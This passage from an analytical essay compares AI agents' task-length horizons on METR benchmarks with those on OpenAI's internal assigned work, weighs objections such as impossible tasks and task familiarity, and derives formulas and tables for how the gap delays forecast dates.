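Naam also reports, more importantly for long-range dates, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or the extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. That period is barely longer than one doubling time at METR's latest pace. The rough calculation from OpenAI's March and October success rates also suggests a slowdown at 80%, but a two-point change in one success rate can easily create or remove it.

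### Objections to the comparison

One of readers' three objections to Naam's argument was that the ECI may be the wrong measure. This matters a lot for the ratios of 133 and 177, but not much for the ratio of 33. If the 3.5 to 7 hours inferred for Astra replaces the ECI estimate, the gap between benchmark and workplace for OpenAI is still a factor of 18 to 35, so the objection reduces that gap by at most about one doubling.

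Another explanation was that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled gives this some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered that finding obvious from watching recent progress (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). But METR measured the speed-up mainly on Anthropic's version of the ECI, so it shows faster progress on benchmarks, which Naam does not dispute. A lead for Anthropic also cannot explain why OpenAI's model does so much worse on OpenAI's work than on benchmarks.

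Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published anything as detailed as OpenAI's. If Anthropic's agents have much longer horizons on assigned work, Anthropic could show this by publishing the same kind of success rates.

The third objection, that some assigned tasks are impossible, is stronger than it sounds because the 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to such tasks. A researcher may ask for an experiment that cannot work, or a fix for a bug that lies in someone else's system, and an agent will fail however capable it is. The table shows how impossible tasks, if spread evenly across all lengths, change the 80% horizon of an agent whose curve has GPT-5's slope ($\beta$ of about 0.8).

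| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% shorter | 2.4 times shorter |
| 15% | 36% shorter | 5.7 times shorter |
| 19% | 45% shorter | about 42 times shorter |
| 20% or more | 47% shorter or worse | none at any length |

If just under 19% of the assigned tasks were impossible, that alone could produce Naam's factor of 33, but it would not explain OpenAI's other figures. Even if 19% of tasks were impossible, an agent with a true 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete over 70% of two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents completed 46%. Impossible tasks probably exaggerate the gap at 80%, but they can explain only a small part of the gap at 50%.

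Familiarity with the work might account for more of the gap. METR's contractors, who were new to its code, took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, its two-hour task could be a 10-to-36-hour task as METR measures it. The gap at 50% is 18-fold, which matches the largest slowdown among the contractors, so familiarity could in principle explain all of it, though it more likely explains part. The rest would come from work that is messier than METR's tasks or depends more on judgment, where Kinniment and colleagues also found that agents lag.

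### How the gap changes the dates

Suppose a benchmark horizon $h$ doubles every $D$ months, while the horizon on some other kind of work is $k$ times shorter and doubles every $D'$ months. Applying the waiting-time formula to both and subtracting gives the delay in reaching a target length $T$:

$$\text{delay} = D\log_2 k + (D' - D)\log_2\left(\frac{kT}{h}\right)$$

When the two doubling times are equal, the second term is zero and the delay is the same for every target task length. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, because $2^5 = 32$. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the delay is 18 months for week-long, month-long and year-long tasks. At seven months per doubling, it is 35 months.

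When the other horizon also grows more slowly, the second term adds a delay to each remaining doubling. The table applies this to Naam's 80% figures for OpenAI, starting from 6.6 hours on benchmarks and 12 minutes on assigned work in mid-October 2026. The last row uses the 19-month doubling time from the rough calculation above.

| 80% horizon | Working week | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|
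| Benchmarks, doubling every 3.6 months | July 2027 | March 2028 | April 2029 |
| Assigned work, 3.6 months | January 2029 | September 2029 | October 2030 |
| Assigned work, 7 months | March 2031 | June 2032 | July 2034 |
| Assigned work, 19 months | 2038 | 2041 | 2047 |

A 33-fold gap would delay the projected dates by a year and a half if growth kept pace, whereas the slow growth that Naam reports over four months would delay them by well over a decade if it lasted. His case against the forecasts therefore depends much more on the growth rate, for which his evidence is weakest, than on the ratios in his headline charts.

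The 50% horizon on OpenAI's work gives less extreme dates. Starting from 2 hours 13 minutes in October and doubling every five months, it reaches a working week in July 2028, a month in May 2029 and a year in November 2030. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, it reaches a month in August 2028 and a year in September 2029. On METR's own tasks, the projected dates are July 2027 for a month and July 2028 for a year. On this evidence, agents would take one to two years longer to handle the month-long jobs that OpenAI's researchers actually assign than to reach a month on METR's chart.
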